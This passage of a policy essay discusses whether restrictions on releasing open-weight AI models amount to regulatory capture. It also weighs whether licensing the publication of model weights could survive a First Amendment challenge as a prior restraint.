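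Critics see a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) cites a warning from David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect large companies from competitors. Mishcon de Reya considers the security concerns credible but thinks restrictions may favor large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. The Next Web notes that in June Anthropic itself objected that the capability behind the government's order was widely available from other models, so on this view a restriction removes the capability only from people who follow the rules.

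That criticism is convincing for abilities that other open-weight models already offer. It is weaker for the first model that can do something dangerous, because people without permission can't yet get that ability from another model. Anthropic stands to gain from limits on open models, but that doesn't make its concern about such a release wrong. Tech Policy Press takes a middle position that seems reasonable. It opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models should have the same duty as others to reduce foreseeable risks.

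Any requirement to get permission before publishing weights would also face a free-speech challenge. According to Lawfare, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment to the government warning that export controls on publishing weights could violate the First Amendment, based on rulings that computer source code is speech. If weights are speech too, requiring a license to publish them would be a prior restraint, a ban that applies before anyone has spoken, and courts rarely allow those.

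The main counterargument is that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, while nobody can read billions of weights. The lack of human choice in setting the weights weakens a developer's copyright claim and may also weaken its speech claim. Even if weights are speech, the government could regulate what they do. In the DeCSS case, the appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld the order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock films.

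Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. In older film censorship cases, courts required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. Similar rules for weights would prevent an agency from blocking a release by never deciding on the application.
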